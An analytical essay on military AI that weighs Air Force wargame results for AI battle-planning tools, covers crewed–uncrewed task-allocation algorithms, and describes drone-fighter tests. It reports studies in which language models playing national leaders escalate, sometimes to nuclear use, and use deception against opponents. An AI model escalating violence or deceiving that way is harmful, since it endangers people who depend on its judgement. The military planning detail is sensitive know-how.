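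Each 2025 DASH event tested one function from the Air Force's Transformational Model, which splits command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. DASH 1 tested "perceive actionable entity", which SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes as deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as striking or resupplying it.

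American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with the new tools. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force's initial analysis found that crews using the tools made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team behind the model, said the software's errors were comparable to human errors.

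The order of the runs weakens the comparison. The crews had practised on a similar scenario before they used the software, and the second scenario may have been easier. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times as fast, but it could account for some of the gain in speed and some of the extra valid solutions.

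### DASH 2: fast plans with subtle faults

In July 2025, DASH 2 tested "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six companies and one team of Air Force programmers took part. The developers first watched crews work without help, then built tools that gave the crews a ranked list of options, often with reasons. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared people working without the software with people using it. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the host squadron's parent wing.

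Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team running the series, told reporters that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff generated three in about 16 minutes. He added that not all of the software's plans would have worked, and that a person would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

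The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The plan could still pass a check of whether the weapon was available, within range and suitable for the target. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every factor and check.

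Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, described the same event more favourably, telling DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were comparable to human ones. Both accounts can be true, since human crews also make unworkable plans. Ohlund also gave the only published quality figure from DASH 2. About 70% of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

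If so, one fault caused about two-thirds of that tool's failures, and developers can remove many bad plans with one repair. But a long list of options may protect a commander less than expected, because a fault of this kind can spoil many of them at once.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be bad. Nobody would read every solution, so the quality of the first few on each list matters most, but the Air Force has not published a separate score for those.

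### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to generating battle courses of action. According to the Air Force's solicitation to companies, listed on the procurement site BidNet Direct, the software starts with a weapon already matched to an effect and works out what support it needs. It then plans a set of linked events to get every participant into position and leave each one somewhere sensible afterwards. A bomber, for example, might need refuelling, intelligence and protection from air defences, all of which depend on its route.

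Seven teams again built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators tried them. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to less familiar ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund's results. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and geography. Of the best tool's courses of action, 97% were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs).

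### How much the 97% figure can bear

The Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report on the series, nor the number of plans it scored or the rules its assessors used. According to the solicitation, DASH 3 was meant to find out how many decision opportunities crews recognised or missed, but the announced results do not include this figure.

If each plan either passed or failed, the percentages set a lower limit on the number of plans. A score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans, with 28 passes, and one that rounds to 48% requires at least 21. The real numbers could be far larger. The percentages could also be averages of assessors' marks, in which case these limits do not apply.

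The 97% is also the score of the best tool, chosen after the results were in, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. The Air Force has not published the other six scores. Suppose that all seven tools really produced valid plans 90% of the time, and that assessors scored 33 independent plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would get 32 or more right, and so score about 97% or better, is about two in three. A headquarters that bought that tool would then get valid plans 90% of the time, not 97%. That would still be well above 48%, so the curse casts more doubt on the size of the tool's lead than on whether it has one.

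The best score reflects the company's preparation as well as its tool. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explained that the company had normalised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The published time of under a minute covers generating plans, but no figure is given for the preparation. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat some of that work whenever the documents changed.

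Weather is a larger gap. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus, but Ohlund said in the official release that it was not a primary one. Because the DASH 3 simulation was weak on weather, the 97% figure cannot show whether developers had fixed the one specific fault that Claude described after DASH 2, which involved cloud.

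The human score needs to be interpreted as carefully as the machine's. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training, given them an hour, and put them under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space systems and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the systems and performance data they normally use.

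The software received the same unfamiliar material as the people, including a briefing pack of about 20 pages with the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about hurried people working outside their specialities, but weaker evidence about an experienced joint staff, which would include a naval officer and an electronic warfare specialist.

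However, the software may have performed worse because it was developed in only two weeks. Claude expected a real programme to take longer and remove more errors. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Why the speed-up figures disagree

The published figures for DASH 2 and DASH 3 measure different things. They include a 400-fold speed-up, a 16-fold speed-up and plans produced "up to 90% faster".

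Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold figure from Claude's numbers. Ten plans in eight seconds is one every 0.8 seconds, while three plans in 16 minutes is one every 320 seconds, or 400 times as long. This compares rates of output. The total time each side took to finish its set of plans differs by a factor of 120, at 960 seconds against eight.

Ohlund gave the 16-fold figure for DASH 2 without explaining it. It cannot come from those times, or from the "less than ten seconds" in Henley's account, which would be at least 96 times as fast as 16 minutes. One guess is that it may describe a whole crew, which needed about one minute with the software because people still had to read the list and choose. That would fit an experiment that compared crews with and without the tools.

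The 90% figure is from DASH 3. If it means that the software took 90% less time, planning time fell from 19 minutes to 1.9, a tenfold speed-up. But Ohlund said the tools needed less than a minute, which would be a reduction of about 95% and a speed-up of more than 19-fold. The official figures are too loosely defined to resolve the discrepancy.

The number of options varies in the same way. Ten plans against three is a little over three times as many, but the figure in the official DASH 2 release is 30 times. One figure may describe a single problem and the other an hour's output.

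For a commander, the useful measure is the time it takes to get a plan that a competent person has checked. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a plan takes two minutes. Three human plans take 16 minutes to write and six to check, or 22 minutes in all. Ten machine plans take eight seconds to write and 20 minutes to check, so the machine process is only about 1.1 times as fast overall, even though it writes each plan 400 times as fast. If the staff checks only the three highest-ranked machine plans, the process takes just over six minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as the human one. Most of the benefit then depends on the software ranking its plans well.

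### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, the Air Force used the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) to connect the functions it had tested separately. MASH again involved six companies and one military team. The first tool recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the systems that could do it, and the third added the support those systems needed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation combined tools from three different companies, linked by a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

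The best-known result is an account by Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. This five- or six-fold gain was for a crew using several tools in sequence, and it reflects normal work more closely than a count of machine-written plans does. But the team had also had an extra week to practise, and the developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the software in response to their comments.

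Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, said the volume and quality of submitted plans rose remarkably in the second week. Neither account includes a viability score. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

MASH was a harder test than the 2025 sprints because each tool had to work with the previous tool's output. A 97% score for the third function, tested alone with a sound match between weapon and target, would not carry over to a chain in which that match might be wrong.

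Another DASH event followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The rules of engagement, which govern when the military may use force, changed while the simulation was running. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund wanted operators to face ambiguous problems, weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". The laboratory's software measured runs with and without the companies' tools and showed the results to everyone immediately, but the release contains no figures for speed or quality.

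### Which properties the experiments measured

"Tactically valid" may cover more than feasibility. An assessor might have rejected a plan because it was reckless or did not serve the commander's purpose. Without the scoring rules, nobody outside the programme can tell how often that happened. The table separates published results from features that were only present in a scenario or tool.

| Event | Feasible | Robust to surprise | Acceptable | Faithful to intent |
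|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Three times as many valid solutions | No published result | "Permissible" actions were part of the task; no separate result | No published result |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 70% for one company | Weather faults reported; no score | No published result | Tools ranked options by intent; no score |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people | Weather effects added by hand; no score | Tools considered risk; no separate result | Intent was in the briefing; no separate result |
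| MASH, May 2026 | Quality reportedly rose; no score | No published result | No published result | No published result |
| DASH, July 2026 | No published result | Rules changed during runs; no score | Scenario included trade-offs; no score | No published result |

Robustness is hard to test. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, as saying on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames, even on the friendly side. The experiments outside the Air Force have a similar gap. COA-GPT, for instance, was tested against an enemy that followed a fixed script.

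Assessors could test robustness without a perfect model of war. They could take each plan that passed, close an airfield, remove a tanker or move the enemy, and count how many plans still worked. They could do the same with the human plans. A human plan with some slack might hold up better than a machine plan that uses every aircraft to the minute, or the software might do better because it could write a new plan in seconds. Either result would be informative if the report counted plans that survived separately from plans that the software replaced.

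### The case for the tools

Despite these limits, the result still favours the tools. More than half of the human plans in DASH 3 failed the assessors' standard. If failures were independent, a crew with three such plans would have about one chance in seven of having no workable option. A headquarters with an unfamiliar problem and only an hour to plan may have nobody better to call on, so the stressed and undertrained crew is the right comparison in that case.

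Operators valued the software as a first draft. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic but came to regard some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for her own work. Her description is more modest than the 97% score but compatible with it, because a plan can be workable with about a fifth of the work left to do.

Software can also widen the range of options a planner considers, which can matter more than saving a few minutes. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop during DASH 2 that he would instinctively send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He had not been trained to make full use of other services' equipment, and the tool helped by showing him an option he would not have considered.

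An older Army study, Fallesen's *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, supports the claim about errors. It found that most teams following a structured procedure by hand made arithmetic errors when they compared courses of action, while teams with computer support did not. The study involved no modern AI, so it also suggests that a headquarters could get some of the benefit from simple, predictable software.

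### Acceptability and the crisis simulations

None of these experiments reports how much violence the software recommended or how an adversary might respond. The closest evidence comes from studies in which language models play the role of governments in fictional crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model play all eight nations in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

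All five models escalated in some form, sometimes with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent, which suggests that training affects the result. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less in the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how GPT models and more than 200 national security experts handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams advising the American president. The models and experts agreed considerably on the general approach but differed significantly on particular actions. The differences depended on which model the researchers used, what strategic instructions it had, and whether it first simulated a discussion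 among the players. Those discussions were implausibly harmonious. Giving the simulated players extreme characters, such as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the results.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

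In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or surrender, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more willing to escalate in games with a deadline.

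Park and colleagues, who want to automate planning, cite work in which frontier models play opposing national leaders as a sign that the models can reason strategically and assess how a conflict might escalate. Payne also found sophisticated reasoning, including deception and attempts to work out what the opponent was thinking. But a model can be good at winning a crisis game and still judge badly whether the crisis is worth a nuclear strike. Payne also compared models with each other, not with people, and 21 games among three models are too few to estimate how often AI escalates in general.

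Inconsistency is a separate problem. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked five models the same question, let them answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. All five gave inconsistent answers, and some of the recommended courses of action had little or nothing in common. Even with the models' built-in randomness turned down to zero, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could cause more variation than that randomness causes when it is on.

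### From crisis games to tactical planning

The rates of nuclear use in Payne's games cannot serve as estimates for tactical software. A model playing a president can decide whether to go to war, while a tactical planning tool normally receives a mission, a list of forces and rules of engagement. Software can also remove forbidden options before anyone sees them. None of the DASH tools had to choose between negotiation and a nuclear strike. The companies that made them are anonymous, and some of the tools may not have used language models.

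The design of a game also affects its results. If a game rewards winning, sets a deadline and imposes no real penalty for destruction, escalation may be a sensible strategy. A staff would have to check whether its own tool has similar incentives. A tool that gains points for every target destroyed and loses none for what happens afterwards has some of these incentives, even if it has never been given a diplomatic scenario.

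Tactical choices can also have strategic effects. In the river evacuation, suppose the far bank lies near a border with a third country. One plan flies the helicopter along that border to save ten minutes, and another stays well inland. Both are feasible, but the first might lead the neighbour to send fighter jets. A tool scored on time and fuel would rank the first plan higher, even if it had no general tendency towards aggression. To score plans for acceptability, somebody would have to estimate the neighbour's likely reaction and include it in the scoring rule.

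The findings on inconsistency apply to military planning more easily than those on escalation, because they do not depend on a model playing a president. A headquarters could test for inconsistency by giving its tool the same mission several times in slightly different words. Some variation is useful when the aim is to generate different options, but it is a warning sign if the tool's preferred plan changes when an officer writes "before dark" instead of "by sunset", or if two headquarters with the same information receive conflicting plans.

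The crisis studies may be most relevant to simulating the enemy. Niewood expects the Air Force to use the same AI tools for both sides of its wargames, and he suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help represent the fog of war. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, however, simulated players with very different characters behaved much alike. Newer models may be better at making different characters behave differently, but the Air Force would need to show that before relying on the personas.

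## Dividing tasks between crewed and uncrewed units

After a commander picks a course of action, someone still has to assign each task to an aircraft, vehicle or team. In a force with both crewed and uncrewed units, these assignments also determine who goes into danger. Software can produce them in well under a second, using a formula that most of the staff will never see.

### The assignment problem

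The simplest version has m units and n tasks. Let c(i, j) be the cost of giving task j to unit i, measured in minutes, fuel or anything else. Let x(i, j) be 1 if unit i does task j and 0 if it doesn't. The software looks for the values of x that minimise

Σ c(i, j) × x(i, j),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a unit with a task. Every task must have exactly one unit, and no unit may have more than one task. Real problems add further constraints, such as fuel, range or the need for a particular sensor.

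In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) assign tasks to maximise a score. A robot's score for a task is the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost, or zero if it can't do the task. They warn that if developers leave out a factor that matters to the overall result, the effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". In a mixed team, developers could easily leave out the risk to the crew, because a formula written for robots has no term for it.

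The river evacuation shows the effect of including it in the formula. Suppose the scouting takes less time than the 70-minute flight considered earlier, and the relay figures include flying into position and setting up the radio link.

| | Scouts the crossing | Holds the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 10 minutes, 2% risk to the crew | 12 minutes, 0.1% risk to the crew |
| Drone | 20 minutes, no crew | 15 minutes, no crew |

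If the helicopter scouts and the drone relays, the tasks take a total of 25 minutes of flying across both aircraft, and the crew faces a 2% risk. If they swap, the total rises to 32 minutes and the risk falls to 0.1%.

### Pricing the risk to a crew

Software that counts only minutes sends the helicopter to scout. To take account of the crew, a developer can price each percentage point of risk at w minutes. The two costs are then

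- helicopter scouts: 25 + 2w
- drone scouts: 32 + 0.1w

They are equal when 1.9w = 7, or when w is about 3.7. The helicopter scouts if w is below that value, and the drone scouts if it is above.

A setting of 3.7 makes one percentage point of risk to the crew equivalent to 3.7 minutes of flying time, so the certain loss of the crew is equivalent to about 370 minutes, or a little over six hours. A commander who heard the setting described that way might well reject it. Choosing the weight is a command decision, even if a programmer typed it in years earlier, but an officer who sees only the finished schedule cannot tell that anyone made that decision.

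The value of w at which the choice flips also depends on other settings. The aircraft fly at the same time, so the evacuees may care only about when the slower one finishes. It finishes after 15 minutes in the first allocation and 20 in the second, and the choice then flips at w = 5/1.9, about 2.6. Errors in the risk estimate also move this value. With w set at 5, lowering the staff's estimate of the helicopter's scouting risk from 2% to 1% switches the scouting task from the drone to the helicopter.

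The alternative to a weight is a hard limit. A commander might forbid any allocation that exposes the crew to more than a 1% risk. The drone would then do the scouting, however much time the helicopter would save. A commander can write a limit into an order, and a subordinate can check that an allocation meets it without knowing the formula.

Limits on risk have their own faults. With a limit of 1% per flight, the software treats a risk of 0.9% as no worse than 0.1%, but rejects a plan with a risk of 1.1% even if it would save two hours while people on the far bank are under fire. A limit on each flight also fails to cap the total risk, because ten flights at 1% each carry a combined risk of about 9.6%. Sometimes no allocation meets the limit, though this can be useful because a person then has to decide openly whether to relax it.

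A limit and a weight work well together because the limit excludes options the commander will not accept and the weight determines the choice among the rest. The software could also display the limit's effects so that a commander can quickly judge the trade-off. Here, the limit adds seven minutes of flying time and reduces risk by 1.9 percentage points.

### Easy and hard versions of the problem

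If each unit takes one task, the number of possible allocations rises from two for two aircraft and two tasks to about 2.4 quintillion for twenty units and twenty tasks. Whether software can find the best allocation depends on the kind of problem. Gerkey and Matarić sort problems into eight classes by whether each robot can do one task at a time or several, whether each task needs one robot or several, and whether the allocation covers only the present moment or a schedule of future tasks.

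The river example is in the easiest class, with one task per robot, one robot per task and no scheduling of future tasks. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, finds the best allocation in this class without trying every combination. When Gerkey and Matarić ran it on an ordinary computer of the time, it allocated 300 tasks to 300 robots in under a second.

The problem becomes much harder if the two aircraft have to scout five crossings over an afternoon, or if one crossing needs both of them at once. Both versions are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly when the problem is large. Software for these problems is designed to find a good schedule, so staff can't assume that one marked "optimised" is the best possible.

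These classes also assume that tasks are independent, a limitation that *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* was meant to remove. The river tasks depend on each other, because a scouting report is of little use if no relay can pass it across the water.

### Central planners and auctions

A central planner collects every unit's costs on one computer and assigns all the tasks there. Gerkey and Matarić think this is probably the better choice for teams of fewer than about 200 robots, because it is fast and needs a manageable number of messages. Their advice comes from robotics research, where radio jamming is not a concern. In war, an enemy may jam the radio or attack the central computer, and units that lose contact with it get no new tasks.

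Auctions divide the tasks among the units. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presented the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which many later methods build on.

1. Each unit's computer calculates a bid for every task, equal to the score the unit would gain by adding that task to its list. It adds the task with the largest gain, as long as the bid beats the highest one it knows of, and repeats this until the list is full.
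2. Neighbouring units exchange tables that show the highest known bid for each task, who made it and how recent the information is. The higher bid wins.
3. A unit that loses a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task.
4. The units repeat these steps until the tables stop changing.

Suppose the two aircraft at the river bid for tasks in an auction, and each can win only one. Let w be 3, and let each bid be 30 minus the cost. The helicopter's bids are 14 for scouting and 17.7 for the relay, and the drone's are 10 and 15. Both aircraft bid first for the relay. The helicopter wins it, and the drone takes the scouting, for a total cost of 32.3. A central planner using the same formula would have sent the helicopter to scout and used the drone as the relay, for a total cost of 31.

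With these figures, the auction switches its allocation at a weight of about 1.05 instead of 3.7. This error protects the crew, but with some other figures the auction's error would endanger them. A commander who approves a weight has therefore not fully settled the trade-off, because the weight's effect also depends on the allocation method.

CBBA is guaranteed to reach an allocation without conflicts whose total score is at least 50% of the best possible, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) explains that the result matches that of a central "greedy" method if the units update in step over an unchanging network. A greedy method repeatedly takes the highest score still available. Suppose the helicopter scores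 10 for scouting and 9 for the relay, while the drone scores 9 for scouting and 0 for the relay because it can't climb high enough. The greedy method gives the scouting to the helicopter and leaves the drone with a task it can't do, for a total of 10. Giving the relay to the helicopter and the scouting to the drone would score 18, the best possible total.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that taking on one task must never make another task worth more to the same unit. Linked tasks can break this condition. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extends CBBA to cover them. In this version, a unit can bid optimistically, assuming that some unit will take the linked task, or pessimistically, waiting until one has.

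The 50% figure also applies to maximising a score. The guarantees are considerably weaker for minimising a cost, as in the river example. Subtracting each cost from 30 turns the costs into scores, but the guarantee still allows high costs. At w = 3, the best total score is 29, and half of that corresponds to a cost of 45.5. Subtracting each cost from 1,000 instead would allow a cost of about 1,015.

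These are worst cases, and Gerkey and Matarić cite anecdotal evidence that greedy methods do extremely well on typical problems. A later algorithm guarantees 63% of the best possible total score, provided that scores never fall as a unit takes on more tasks. For mixed teams, the original CBBA lets each unit score tasks in its own way, so a helicopter's bid can include crew risk while a drone's does not. This partly answers the objection in a survey, *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that conventional CBBA assumes all units are alike.

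### When links fail and pictures differ

Suppose a hill blocks the radio just as the auction starts. The drone doesn't receive the helicopter's bid for the relay, so both aircraft fly to the relay point and neither scouts, even though the allocation on each aircraft's computer looks complete.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. Four simulated robots divided ten targets before moving. An allocation was complete if it covered every target once, and stable if it then stayed unchanged for a set number of rounds. With perfect links, a version of CBBA for units that don't update in step reached a stable allocation in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, it reached a complete allocation at some point in 35 trials, but a stable one in only nine.

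Two of the other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even with half the messages lost. In one of them, the robots send no bids. Each robot solves the whole problem itself, and they all reach the same answer because they run the same calculation on the same data. But every robot in this test started with the same list of targets and positions. Units in a real operation may have different lists, and could then reach different answers.

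Losing messages did less damage in a second set of simulations, where the robots kept replanning as they moved. For the method without bids, the longest route averaged 22.1 steps with perfect links and 24.9 when 40% of messages were lost. With the settings meant to minimise total travel, robots also made between about one and three visits per mission to targets that a teammate had already reached. A duplicate visit adds little travel on an empty grid with no enemy, but it can expose a helicopter crew to needless danger. The simulator never dropped the messages that prevent collisions, so the results do not show how safely the robots would have moved if those messages had been lost.

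Units can also hold different pictures of the situation even when communications between them work perfectly. Choi and colleagues designed CBBA for this case. The units need to agree only on the winning bids, so they can divide the tasks without conflict even if their maps differ. But this agreement doesn't make the winning unit's map correct. Suppose the drone has detected gunfire at the crossing and the report has not reached the helicopter. The drone's computer lowers its bid for the scouting, while the helicopter's bid stays the same. The helicopter can then win the task because it has less information about the danger. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, in which the auction favours the unit that most overestimates a task's safety.

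Allocation becomes harder when tasks appear or change during a mission, because the units have to agree again. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) treats how quickly they do so as critical. The *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* paper reports that a variant of CBBA that sends messages only when something changes cut communication by 52% with no loss of performance. Fewer transmissions also make units harder to detect, but each lost message may then matter more.

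### People as a limited resource

A drone without a crew still needs somebody's attention. A common estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise, called fan-out, is

N = 1 + T ÷ A,

where T is how long a vehicle can run unattended and A is how long the person then has to spend on it. A drone that flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives N = 10.

The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time that vehicles spend waiting when the operator is busy or has not noticed a problem. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added this waiting time in a 2008 study using simulated drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, enough to reduce ten drones to about three. The drop was mainly due to operators losing track of the situation.

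In an experiment that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. Allocation software could use that figure as a limit, so that if each drone takes up 10% of an operator's time, no operator is assigned more than seven.

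Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person had supervised a much larger group, a swarm of 100 ground and air robots, and completed the missions in a field exercise. The exercise was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The person's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. The results are compatible, because a person who gives one order to a large group makes fewer decisions per robot than one who redirects each missile. None of these operators was also flying a fighter, and a count of vehicles means little without the number of decisions each vehicle requires.

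Frequent reassignment also uses up attention. Gerkey and Matarić describe robot football teams that reconsider every player's role about ten times a second, and one team that prevents excessive switching by letting robots swap roles only if both would benefit. People need a stronger safeguard. In the river example with w set at 4, the choice changes when the estimated risk of scouting by helicopter passes about 1.85%. If new sensor reports move the estimate back and forth between 1.8% and 1.9%, the software will send the crew to the crossing, recall it and send it again. Allowing a new allocation only if it saves at least five minutes would stop this, but would sometimes keep a slightly worse allocation in place.

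When a drone's operator hands control to a helicopter crew, the crew needs time to learn where the drone is, how much battery it has and what it was about to do. For a moment, each side may think the other is in charge, or both may send orders. Pilots who share a cockpit deal with this by having one say that they are handing over control and the other confirm that they have taken it. Drone handovers need a similar procedure, and a rule for what the drone does if the link drops during the handover.

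It can be unclear who has the authority to assign a drone's tasks even when it is clear who controls it. A helicopter crew may depend on the drone as its relay while headquarters has the right to reassign it, and the allocation software may move it because another task has a higher score. The order should state who may give the drone tasks and whose requests come first, though this doesn't settle who is legally responsible for the result.

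Crewed units can also face more risk than the commander approved if they have to take over from a failed machine. Suppose the commander accepts the slower allocation because it puts the crew at only 0.1% risk. The drone then breaks down at the crossing, and the software assigns the scouting to the best unit still available, the helicopter. If the drone fails one time in five and the helicopter's scouting risk is still 2%, the crew's overall risk is about 0.1 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.5%, five times the figure the commander approved. The software could include the fallback in the risk it displays, or require new approval before a crew replaces a machine.

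### Does sending drones reduce danger?

The river example makes a strong case for drones. Over 1,000 such missions, an army would lose 20 crews on average if the helicopter scouted and one if the drone did. Using the drone adds seven minutes of flying time per mission. Even with the fallback included, the army would lose five crews instead of 20. Army leaders make the same argument when they say soldiers should not have to shed blood to make first contact with an enemy.

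Using uncrewed units may protect fewer people if commanders respond by taking more risks. A commander who would never order a pilot over a defended border may send a drone, and the neighbouring country's reaction can then endanger people who were safe before. However, in wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national security professionals and reported in 2022, players responded with less force to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore make clashes more frequent but easier to contain.

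A drone is also less expendable than its price suggests if people depend on it. If the relay drone is lost, the two banks lose contact, and a crew may have to fly into danger to restore it. An allocation formula that counts only the aircraft's price will rate the relay drone and a spare on the ground as equally expendable.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The largest American test of these ideas is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is building uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) lists planned roles that include strike, reconnaissance, electronic warfare and acting as decoys for piloted aircraft. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A, which followed that October. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready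 aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all.

A CCA's mission-autonomy software turns an order into a series of actions, and a separate flight-control system flies the aircraft. The two connect through a government-owned standard, so the Air Force can put one company's software on another company's jet. It had done this on both designs by February 2026. In a General Atomics test of software from Collins Aerospace, an operator at a ground console sent the YFQ-42A mission-level commands for more than four hours, and the company reported that the aircraft followed them accurately.

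This arrangement keeps the Air Force from depending on one supplier and lets it fix faults quickly. Shield AI, which makes a rival program called Hivemind, expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Each update produces a combination of aircraft and software that has never flown. In late September 2026, the Air Force said it was close to choosing its supplier of mission-autonomy software, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

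The tests have become more realistic in stages. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that earlier trials used inert weapons and checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. The Air Force stressed that people retained oversight of weapon release. By 1 December, the YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

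The closest published test of a pilot dividing work with a drone took place in October 2026. An F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* relays the Air Force's account of the test. A year earlier, General Atomics had paid for a similar demonstration with an F-22 and an older drone, the MQ-20. The 2026 account doesn't include a measure of the pilot's workload or a count of misunderstood instructions. The test involved only one drone, so it can't show how many a pilot could direct.

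On 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and had them practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models they were.

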